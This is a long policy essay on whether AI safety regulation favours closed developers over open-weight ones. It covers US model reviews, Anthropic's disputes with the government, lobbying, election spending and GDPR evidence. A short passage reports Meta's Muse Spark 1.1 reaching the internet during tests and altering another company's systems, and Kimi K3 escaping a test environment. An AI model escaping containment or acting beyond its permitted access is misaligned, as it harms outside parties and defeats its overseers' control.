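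Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy still helps these companies because they have seen the rules, while the administration left most open-source developers out of the preview. Open developers lose little for now because they have no review to prepare for, but that exemption may not last. In Mitchell (2026), *SCOOP*, people familiar with the August meeting say that officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open models. If they do, the companies included in the preview will have a head start of months over newcomers in influencing the procedure and adjusting to it.

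Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, says in Mitchell's report that there may be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. A published test would let developers train a model to pass it, or to fail it, and could tell foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. Publishing the deadlines, the grounds for choosing trusted partners and the way to challenge a decision would do neither. A fellow at the Federation of American Scientists is working on a proposal for published partner criteria and independent assessment. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested the framework under the freedom of information law.

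The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system and found it unclear which models it covered. In early December, Hashim and colleagues still described review before release as the administration's current practice. It is harder to establish whether open models remain exempt, because officials can change an unpublished framework without announcing it.

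In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's new term for AI, which may eventually have a say in security reviews. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's head of research, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, the force will coordinate federal policy, deal with companies and public groups, and report to the president and his chief of staff. Half its leaders come from intelligence and defence, which won't reassure people worried about military influence. But its announced mandate is to coordinate policy rather than test models, and does not include the NSA director's power to designate models.

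### Anthropic's two disputes with the government

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that security agencies and closed AI companies often want different things, which would be surprising if safety rules were a bargain between them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* recounts that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not practically enforce a nationality rule across a shared cloud service. The order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic called it disproportionate, arguing that customers could get the same capability from rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order because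 it had taken the best models away from defenders. The ban was over by early August.

China's Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Z.ai's shares rose 33 per cent. The order took a leading closed model off the market and helped to sell a Chinese open one, so it is hard to explain as a favour to closed developers, although Anthropic's American rivals may have gained customers too.

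The other dispute was about what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's view that the danger lay in Anthropic's ability to influence its own models. In August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

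Neither dispute rules out cooperation elsewhere, and other companies may be more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. The disputes also support one part of Howard's argument. The government could put pressure on Anthropic because a single company controlled every public copy of the model. If the weights had been published, existing users would have kept their copies however much officials pressured the developer.

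### Export controls on weights, and the proposal to ban Chinese models

The United States had tried to control exports of weights once before. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not apply to published weights; the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of letting developers publish them outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, because an adversary would have no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download.

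The rule therefore put the licensing burden on closed developers, though more closed models would have become exempt as open models improved. The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Fable 5 order a year later was in one way more intrusive, because it restricted who could use a model even if the weights never left Anthropic's control. The Biden rule had mainly restricted where weights could be sent.

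In July 2026 the US government turned its attention to Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot, a Beijing company, had released Kimi K3, and SiliconANGLE reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of training the model by distillation. According to The Next Web, the White House named Anthropic's Fable as the source, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

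Whatever its motive, such a ban would have protected closed American developers from cheap competition. Anthropic, whose model Moonshot had allegedly distilled, had an obvious interest in it. Because Anthropic had not signed the industry's open letter, critics such as David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the administration, accused it of trying to cripple open source. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He argued that a ban on business use would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American companies, or affect models that China trains in secret for its army. He conceded that it would shield American AI companies from competition.

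Amodei's denial carries some weight because he also argued against a measure that would have helped his company. But his alternatives would bring Anthropic some commercial benefit too. He wants stricter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The industry proposals he praises would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The first two measures would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. The tests would apply to Anthropic as well, and their effect on open developers would depend on the standard required.

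By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a milder bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill would leave companies free to choose which models to use, and American open-weight developers would benefit most.

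### The case for reviewing open models too

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models as a category would be a terrible idea, but thinks the August framework went too far the other way. His best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during cybersecurity tests because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that decision should exempt it from tests that 1.1 would need. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

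The usual objection to testing open models is that users can strip their safeguards. As with Oktenli's argument, the better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards first. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also get round a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. This is true but overstates the similarity, because the provider of a closed model can still police the fine-tuning it offers, and distillation requires someone to train another model.

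MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom he quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop law-abiding companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. Governments ban many things that criminals still get, and the bans make those things harder to find. American law can reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, so a banned model would be much less convenient to use. For developers and users abroad, he would rely on cooperation with China, which he would encourage by making safety tests a condition of access to the American market.

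Much of this disagreement is about timing. Peng's objection hardly applies to a review before an American developer's release, which can prevent the model from spreading at all. It has much more force once the weights are public, or if the developer is in Beijing and would publish them whatever the US government decided. The comparison with guns also fails in those cases, because weights, unlike guns, can be copied for free. The model's size matters too, because a cloud company could refuse to host a banned model that needs a rack of specialised chips, but nobody could similarly block one that runs on a laptop.

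Extending the present framework to open models would also make the fear of military control more reasonable. An open-weight developer would be submitting its models to an intelligence agency for review under secret criteria, and could face export controls if it declined. MacCarthy himself calls the framework voluntary in name only for that reason, and wants Congress to replace it with a permanent programme that is accountable to the public. A civilian agency with published procedures could run the same tests and call on the NSA for the parts that need classified knowledge. It is therefore consistent to support testing open models but oppose letting the NSA decide which ones to cover.

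### Armed forces that use open weights

The armed forces have their own reasons to want open models. They can adapt one with classified data on a sealed network, and no supplier can object to how they use it. Oktenli notes that the June memorandum on national security calls for a range of suppliers that includes open-source technology, and *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* notes that the military already relies on open-source software. The appeals court's reasoning in the Anthropic case gives the military another reason. If a supplier's influence over its model is a security risk, a downloaded copy that the supplier can't access removes that risk.

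In November 2024, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models. That month, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool called ChatBIT by fine-tuning an earlier Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

So restricting open release would not obviously serve the military, and armies can use openly released models too. Howard can still claim that openness prevents a monopoly, since an army's citizens and enemies can download the same published model. This is only partly true, because the army can add secret data and far more computing power. Khlaaf and colleagues' warning also applies to downloaded models. An army that builds on public weights inherits whatever somebody planted in the training data, and inspecting the weights may not reveal it.

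Open release is least attractive to a developer who objects to military use on principle, because once the weights are published, the developer can only invoke the licence. Anthropic could negotiate with the Pentagon over how it used Claude, though this led to a long court case.

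## Who lobbied for which rules

Most lobbying happens in private, and the public record consists of testimony, endorsements, election filings and the occasional leak. That is enough to partly test the charge of deliberate regulatory capture, because the record often shows whether closed developers asked for rules that would burden open releases more than their own products.

### Licensing and the accusations of 2023

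The charge that safety rules favour large institutions largely goes back to 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards. At the same hearing, an IBM executive opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead.

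A revocable licence suits closed models much better than open ones, because nobody can take back published weights. But Altman also told the senators not to burden start-ups and open-source projects with requirements that only a company like OpenAI could meet. The following week OpenAI wrote that projects below a high capability threshold should need no licence. So OpenAI asked for a barrier to entry, but only at the frontier. Congress never created the agency. Ball thinks such requests are rare and that large technology firms more often turn existing rules to their advantage.

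In late October 2023, just before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Around the same time, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. Hassabis rejected the accusation. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta was giving away its Llama models while the other three companies sold access to theirs.

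Mozilla published an open letter on 31 October, with LeCun and Ng among its signatories. They accepted that people could abuse open models but called it naive to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. They named no company and made no claim about anyone's motives, so their argument holds up better than the accusations because it doesn't depend on whether Altman was sincere.

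### What companies wanted from the AI Act

In Brussels, OpenAI had asked for lighter rules. A paper it sent to EU officials in 2022, later obtained by *Time* magazine, argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not be treated as high-risk in themselves. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not classify them that way. OpenAI could consistently oppose these rules and support others in the Senate, but someone who had heard only the Senate testimony would have misjudged what the company wanted in Europe.

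Mistral argued that the EU should regulate products built on AI models, not the models themselves. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, held shares in the company. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the models instead of binding law. The EU adopted binding duties anyway, with an exemption for smaller open models. In February 2024 Mistral released its best model as a closed service and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed some legislators who had listened to its case for European openness.

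Open-source groups asked for narrower changes. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper with Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and two other organisations, made five requests:

- Define the components of an AI system clearly.
- Confirm that developing open components together and putting them in a public repository does not trigger the Act's duties.
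- Have the new AI Office work with the open-source community.
- Allow limited testing of research systems in real conditions.
- Set proportionate duties for foundation models (large general-purpose models), with separate treatment for open ones.

The open-source groups counted several hundred open models that met the draft law's definition of a foundation model. The final Act reserved its heaviest duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which exempted nearly all of those open models from them. The groups appear to have got what they wanted, but France and Mistral were also pressing for lighter duties, and the public record does not show whose request made the difference. The groups also had commercial interests, since Hugging Face is a company and Microsoft owns GitHub.

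### Positions on the American bills

The table shows who took which side on the main American measures. Encode is a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety laws, and TechNet represents technology companies.

| Measure | Supporters | Opponents, or those who wanted it weaker |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator; Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI also objected |
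| SB 53, California, 2025 | Encode; Anthropic | TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce; OpenAI wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and the political network Leading the Future, all for the final version | Leading the Future opposed the stronger version |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress, 2026 | Safety advocates, who preferred it to Anthropic's draft | Anthropic circulated a weaker draft |
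| A federal law that overrides state laws | Leading the Future | The rival network Public First, unless the federal law is comprehensive |

MONITOR and SAFE are too recent for much of a lobbying record to exist.

OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, as did Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. If closed developers had wanted strict safety rules to hurt open rivals, the bill would have been a good opportunity, because its duty to safeguard derivative models was harder on open developers. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes much of the industry as fighting even this narrow measure as hard as it could. OpenAI said it opposed the bill because Congress, not California, should regulate frontier models. This is consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency, though it was also convenient while Congress was doing nothing.

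In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support SB 1047 only with changes, including dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made both changes in August, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic, a leading closed developer, had therefore helped to make the bill less burdensome for open developers as well as closed ones.

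New York Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to reduce the RAISE Act's reporting duties and penalties, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future then supported the amended bill, while spending millions to defeat Alex Bores, the legislator who had pushed for the stronger version.

### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, account for most of the industry's election money.

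| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national law in place of state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Super PACs' spending on congressional races | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Money raised, as the groups report it | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million, not for use in elections; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
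| Largest contest | $8.2 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores |

The figures for Leading the Future's spending and donors come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Public First's total is the sum of $18.5 million for its Democratic arm, from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), and $7.9 million for its Republican arm, from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Public First's lead committee has spent nothing directly on candidates, according to Transformer's *Public First* (2026). These totals run to early December. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a higher figure of $79 million for all AI super PACs.

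The fundraising figures come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). They include money raised by affiliated groups that do not have to name their donors. Leading the Future's super PACs have disclosed $80.8 million, so at least $59 million of its reported total is outside those filings. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports Anthropic's second donation to Public First's parent organisation, made in July and equal to its first in February. Anthropic's ban on using its money in elections has limited effect, since its donations free up the organisation's other money to spend on candidates.

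Leading the Future gets 93 per cent of its disclosed money from the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz and from the Brockmans. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in both open and closed developers, while the Brockmans' wealth depends on a company that sells closed models. These donors apparently all favour light regulation, whatever their views on open weights. CNBC found that the two networks differ mainly over whether federal law should override state laws, and that both support some safeguards. The donations are therefore poor evidence about open weights in particular, though they show that the larger network wants fewer rules.

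The networks together spent about $23 million on Bores's Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In the autumn the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. By October even Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

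Public First's Republican arm spent about $1 million supporting Representative Celeste Maloy, who later co-sponsored the SAFE AI Act. The money could have bought goodwill, but it shows only that Public First wanted Maloy in Congress, not that it wanted this draft or helped write it. Open-weight developers might suspect Anthropic's influence, because Anthropic gives money to the group's parent organisation and critics say the draft would keep frontier models closed. But the draft's strictest provisions would also bind Anthropic, whose own bill contained nothing like them.

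### The dispute of July 2026

The argument over Chinese models began before the open letter. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee in June, accusing Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it knew of. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and said on 21 July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. The United States had no detailed standards for its own models at the time.

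Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's position was less clear than the headline suggests. It had released an open-weight model itself, and its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". OpenAI wanted a national framework for quickly evaluating new models, but did not explain how open models would fit into it.

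*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July. Masnick credits Nvidia with organising it, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft. The signatories asked the government not to restrict open models prematurely, and to tie any protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They also asked it to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

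The three leading developers of closed models did not sign the first version. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, after their absence had attracted attention. That left Anthropic, which replied on Monday. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes it as the most prominent holdout. A signature added after two days of bad publicity is weak evidence of what a company's lobbyists tell officials, and OpenAI had been warning officials about open models that same week.

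On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Willison lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. A slowdown would probably affect the largest closed laboratories first, since they do the most automated research. But a joint slowdown could also protect the leaders if it kept competitors from catching up, so the letter is only modest evidence against a commercial motive.

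### What the signatories sell

The signatories of the open-weights letter mostly have something to gain from open models.

| Business | Examples | Commercial interest in open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More organisations running their own models means more buyers |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave | Customers rent machines to run models that the cloud company did not pay to train |
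| Open-weight models | Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Rules on release would restrict their main way of reaching users |
| Closed models | OpenAI, Google | Both also publish the weights of weaker models |
| Hosting and developer tools | Hugging Face, GitHub, Ollama | More models and users on their services |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Cheap models lower the costs of the start-ups they own shares in |
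| Other software and services | Uber, Spotify, Notion | Lower bills and a stronger position in negotiations with AI suppliers |
| Non-profit organisations | EleutherAI, Linux Foundation | Little to sell, though companies pay to belong to the Linux Foundation |

Chip and cloud companies have a particularly strong interest in open-weight models because people use computing power and models together, so when models become cheaper, customers have more to spend on computing. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for a closed model, and the developer spends $40,000 of that on computing. With a free model that did the same work, the hospital could spend $60,000 on computing and still save $40,000. The computing seller's revenue would rise by 50%, and the closed developer would lose its customer.

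Many signatories also earn money from closed models. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The letter's requests for more computing power and shared training data would help universities but also increase sales for several of the largest signatories. These commercial interests don't make the letter's arguments wrong. But some of the world's most valuable companies were defending open weights, so the dispute was not simply between large closed companies and small open developers.

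### Amodei's three requests and the critics' answer

In the reply Anthropic published, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He made three requests rather than asking for a ban on Chinese models, and each affects open developers differently.

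The first was tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression, and he argues that China cannot get ahead without American chips. Although his argument is not about open models, the controls could affect them greatly, because Chinese companies publish most of the capable ones. If the controls delayed those models, an American start-up that depends on them would have to use weaker ones or pay a closed provider.

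He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, because it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. Masnick answers that distillation is a form of learning, not theft, and finds the complaint hypocritical from a company that had to pay authors a large settlement over a library of pirated books. He also doubts that Moonshot could have distilled K3 from Fable 5, which had been available only briefly. According to Axios, other critics worry that treating distillation as intellectual property theft would in effect restrict open models whose developers had not done it.

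That worry seems to me well founded if the rule is broad.

The web is full of AI-written text, so almost any new model has trained on some text from Claude or ChatGPT. A small developer accused of distillation might struggle to prove its innocence and could not easily afford the lawsuit. A rule limited to fake accounts and millions of automated requests would avoid most of these problems. Amodei and the letter's signatories both say they want targeted measures, so they may disagree mainly about how a law should define the offence.

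The last request was mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei wants to use tests to find out whether open models are riskier, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make them safer. He adds that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons. The signatories' preference for acting on demonstrated harm is hard to reconcile with mandatory testing, because by the time an open model has done harm, nobody can withdraw it. But critics are right that the same test is harder for a model to pass if users can remove its safeguards.

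None of Anthropic's three requests would stop people from downloading, studying or modifying a model that passed its tests, so Masnick's full headline, which says Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes open models good, goes too far. But together the requests would probably make capable open models scarcer, and that would bring customers to Anthropic, which according to Masnick has never released one.

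### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A private draft is better evidence than a public statement because it was not written to impress the public. If Anthropic were using safety rules to keep out open rivals, the draft would probably contain strict licensing or duties that open developers cannot meet.

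*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is weak. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices, but the evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

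To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's or the evaluators' views. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would override the state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

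Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. None of the provisions he describes singles out open weights. Cheap audits and a high bar for blocking a model would help open developers too, and a single federal law would save them from filing separate forms in several states. So the draft counts against the claim that Anthropic uses safety law to shut out open competitors.

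It fits better with the other kind of capture, in which a company weakens the rules that apply to itself. Three months earlier, Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies, while OpenAI endorsed a milder version. Amodei had also called publicly for mandatory tests. A law with self-certified evaluators would technically provide them, but most readers of his July statement would not have expected such a law.

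Hashim suggests a more sympathetic motive, that Anthropic had reason to fear giving officials more power after its two disputes with the government. The company may also have expected Congress to strengthen the draft, or thought that only a weak bill could pass. Nobody outside the company can tell from the text which explanation is right. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

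### What researchers have measured

Individual episodes can be chosen to suit an argument, so systematic studies are a useful check. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who described several routes of influence, most of which don't appear in lobbying registers. These routes included agenda-setting and academic research. Thirteen experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven mentioned influence through the media, and seven mentioned the deference that officials show to prestigious companies.

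In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge analyse how technical measures that companies present as solutions to privacy, fairness or safety problems can also influence the law. Their examples include encryption, synthetic data, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques. A company that trains on synthetic data, for instance, might argue that privacy law no longer applies because the data describes no real person. If a company designs the standard safety test for its own models, regulators may adopt that test instead of writing their own. The analysis is legal and conceptual, so it explains how safety language could serve a company but does not estimate how often it does. The danger Yew and Judge describe is that safety talk prevents binding rules, which runs against the usual complaint about open models.

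The largest of these studies, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), draws on 13,698 written comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. The researchers removed short attachments, mass mailings and supplementary material, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and checked its output against a hand-labelled sample. About four in five of the extracted citations were correct.

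A study of citations in regulatory comments tested the idea of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Businesses cited less than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave the legal argument to them. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, but when they did, nearly two-thirds of those citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed.

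Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. This is reasonable, but counting citations misses the most important information. An AI company's advantage is what it knows about its own models, customers and costs, which it can include in a comment without citing anything or share in a meeting. Tran and colleagues also note that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

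### From access to influence

Federal lobbying disclosures list how much a company spent, which bills it discussed and which parts of government it contacted. The company doesn't have to state which side it took or what wording it wanted. A company that spent $1 million fighting a testing requirement and one that spent $1 million supporting it could file almost identical forms. The disclosures are good evidence of access, but evidence of a company's aims has to come from endorsements, letters and leaked drafts.

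Motives are even harder to establish. Amodei says he has held his views on authoritarian governments and the misuse of AI for many years, which makes it less likely that he invented them in July to hurt Moonshot. But a sincere belief can also be profitable, and a company may hire people partly because they hold it. LeCun's motives are hard to establish for the same reason, since he defended open models while he worked for Meta.

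Researchers also struggle to show that lobbying changed a rule. Tran and colleagues cite work by Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments, particularly from well-resourced groups, but rejected them, apparently to protect the rule in court. The best evidence comes from comparing successive drafts with each company's requests, such as Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047. But other companies and open-source developers also wanted a lighter bill, so Anthropic may have received credit for changes that legislators would have made anyway.

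## Effects of earlier regulation and estimates of compliance cost

A rule can favour large companies even if nobody lobbied for it to do so. The laws on frontier models are too new to show whether they have this effect, so the best evidence comes from older technology rules. Economists have studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, far more than the others. It became enforceable on 25 May 2018, applies to organisations anywhere that target people in the EU, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue.

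### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside suppliers for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and these suppliers often handle personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used. Their software, which simulated a user in France, visited the sites 14 times between May and December 2018. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen by 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4.

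Small suppliers lost the most. The usual measure of market concentration squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results, so ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. In that first week, the score rose by 17 per cent for all suppliers, from 146 to 171, and by 25 per cent for advertising, from 348 to 436. These scores are still low, partly because a site can use many suppliers at once. Of the sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, nearly 99 per cent kept Google.

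The study has no comparison group because websites outside the EU also had to comply if they targeted Europeans, and many changed how they treated European visitors. The researchers could therefore only compare sites before and after the deadline. They trust the one-week figures most, because other causes had little time to affect them. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration increased.

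By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Among the large categories, only advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was still clearly more concentrated than before, by 6.3 per cent. But regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have gone back to their old suppliers because they saw little risk in it. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that markets soon adjust to regulation, and a law that regulators enforced from the start could have a longer effect.

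### Apps that disappeared and apps that never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that later reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, so the missing apps probably included many that people would have liked. The researchers estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions fell from about 50 to 44 per cent, partly because of an existing trend.

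A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the GDPR caused the apps to disappear. Google was removing outdated apps from its store at the time, and Apple's store, which had always removed such apps, saw no similar drop. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies and concluded that the timing didn't fit, but the response argues that they missed the most important policy.

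Some of the evidence fits both explanations. The apps that disappeared had received few updates, which could mean that their developers didn't want to pay for compliance or that Google was removing old software. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with between 38 and 50 per cent of those by developers in six countries outside the EU. The law may have affected developers all over the world, or the apps may have disappeared for another reason.

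The fall in new apps is more convincing because it also happened in Apple's store. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. The decline lasted. About 200,000 new apps entered Google's store each quarter before the GDPR, compared with about 60,000 a quarter in 2020, although other causes could have added to the fall in the two years after the GDPR took effect.

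### Investment in young companies

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) estimates GDPR's effect on venture deals in Europe, using the United States as a comparison group. It subtracts the change in American deals from the change in European deals, a method called difference-in-differences. If European deals fell from 100 to 80 a month while American deals rose from 100 to 105, the estimated effect would be 25 fewer deals a month.

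This first version covered only four months after the GDPR took effect and found 17.6 per cent fewer deals. The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found that deals fell by 26.1 per cent, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Companies up to three years old lost 30 per cent of their deals. The effects were largest in the first six months, and some persisted for the next six.

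If the GDPR led investors to move money from Europe to America, this method counts the move twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain. A general European slowdown would also distort the result. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, account for such a slowdown by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't. They found a relative fall of 19 per cent in European funding rounds that had American investors but no European ones. This is good evidence that the GDPR discouraged some foreign investors, though it covers only one kind of deal.

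### Contrary findings, and open-source developers

Most economic studies of the GDPR find that it harmed companies, and small ones more than large ones, according to *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023). But this review also includes studies that found little or no harm. One study of nearly 267,000 European and American companies found no statistically significant effect on profit margins overall, though margins fell in industries that depend on data. Another found that news websites published as much new content as before. In a German survey, larger companies were more likely than smaller ones to report that data protection law complicated their innovation.

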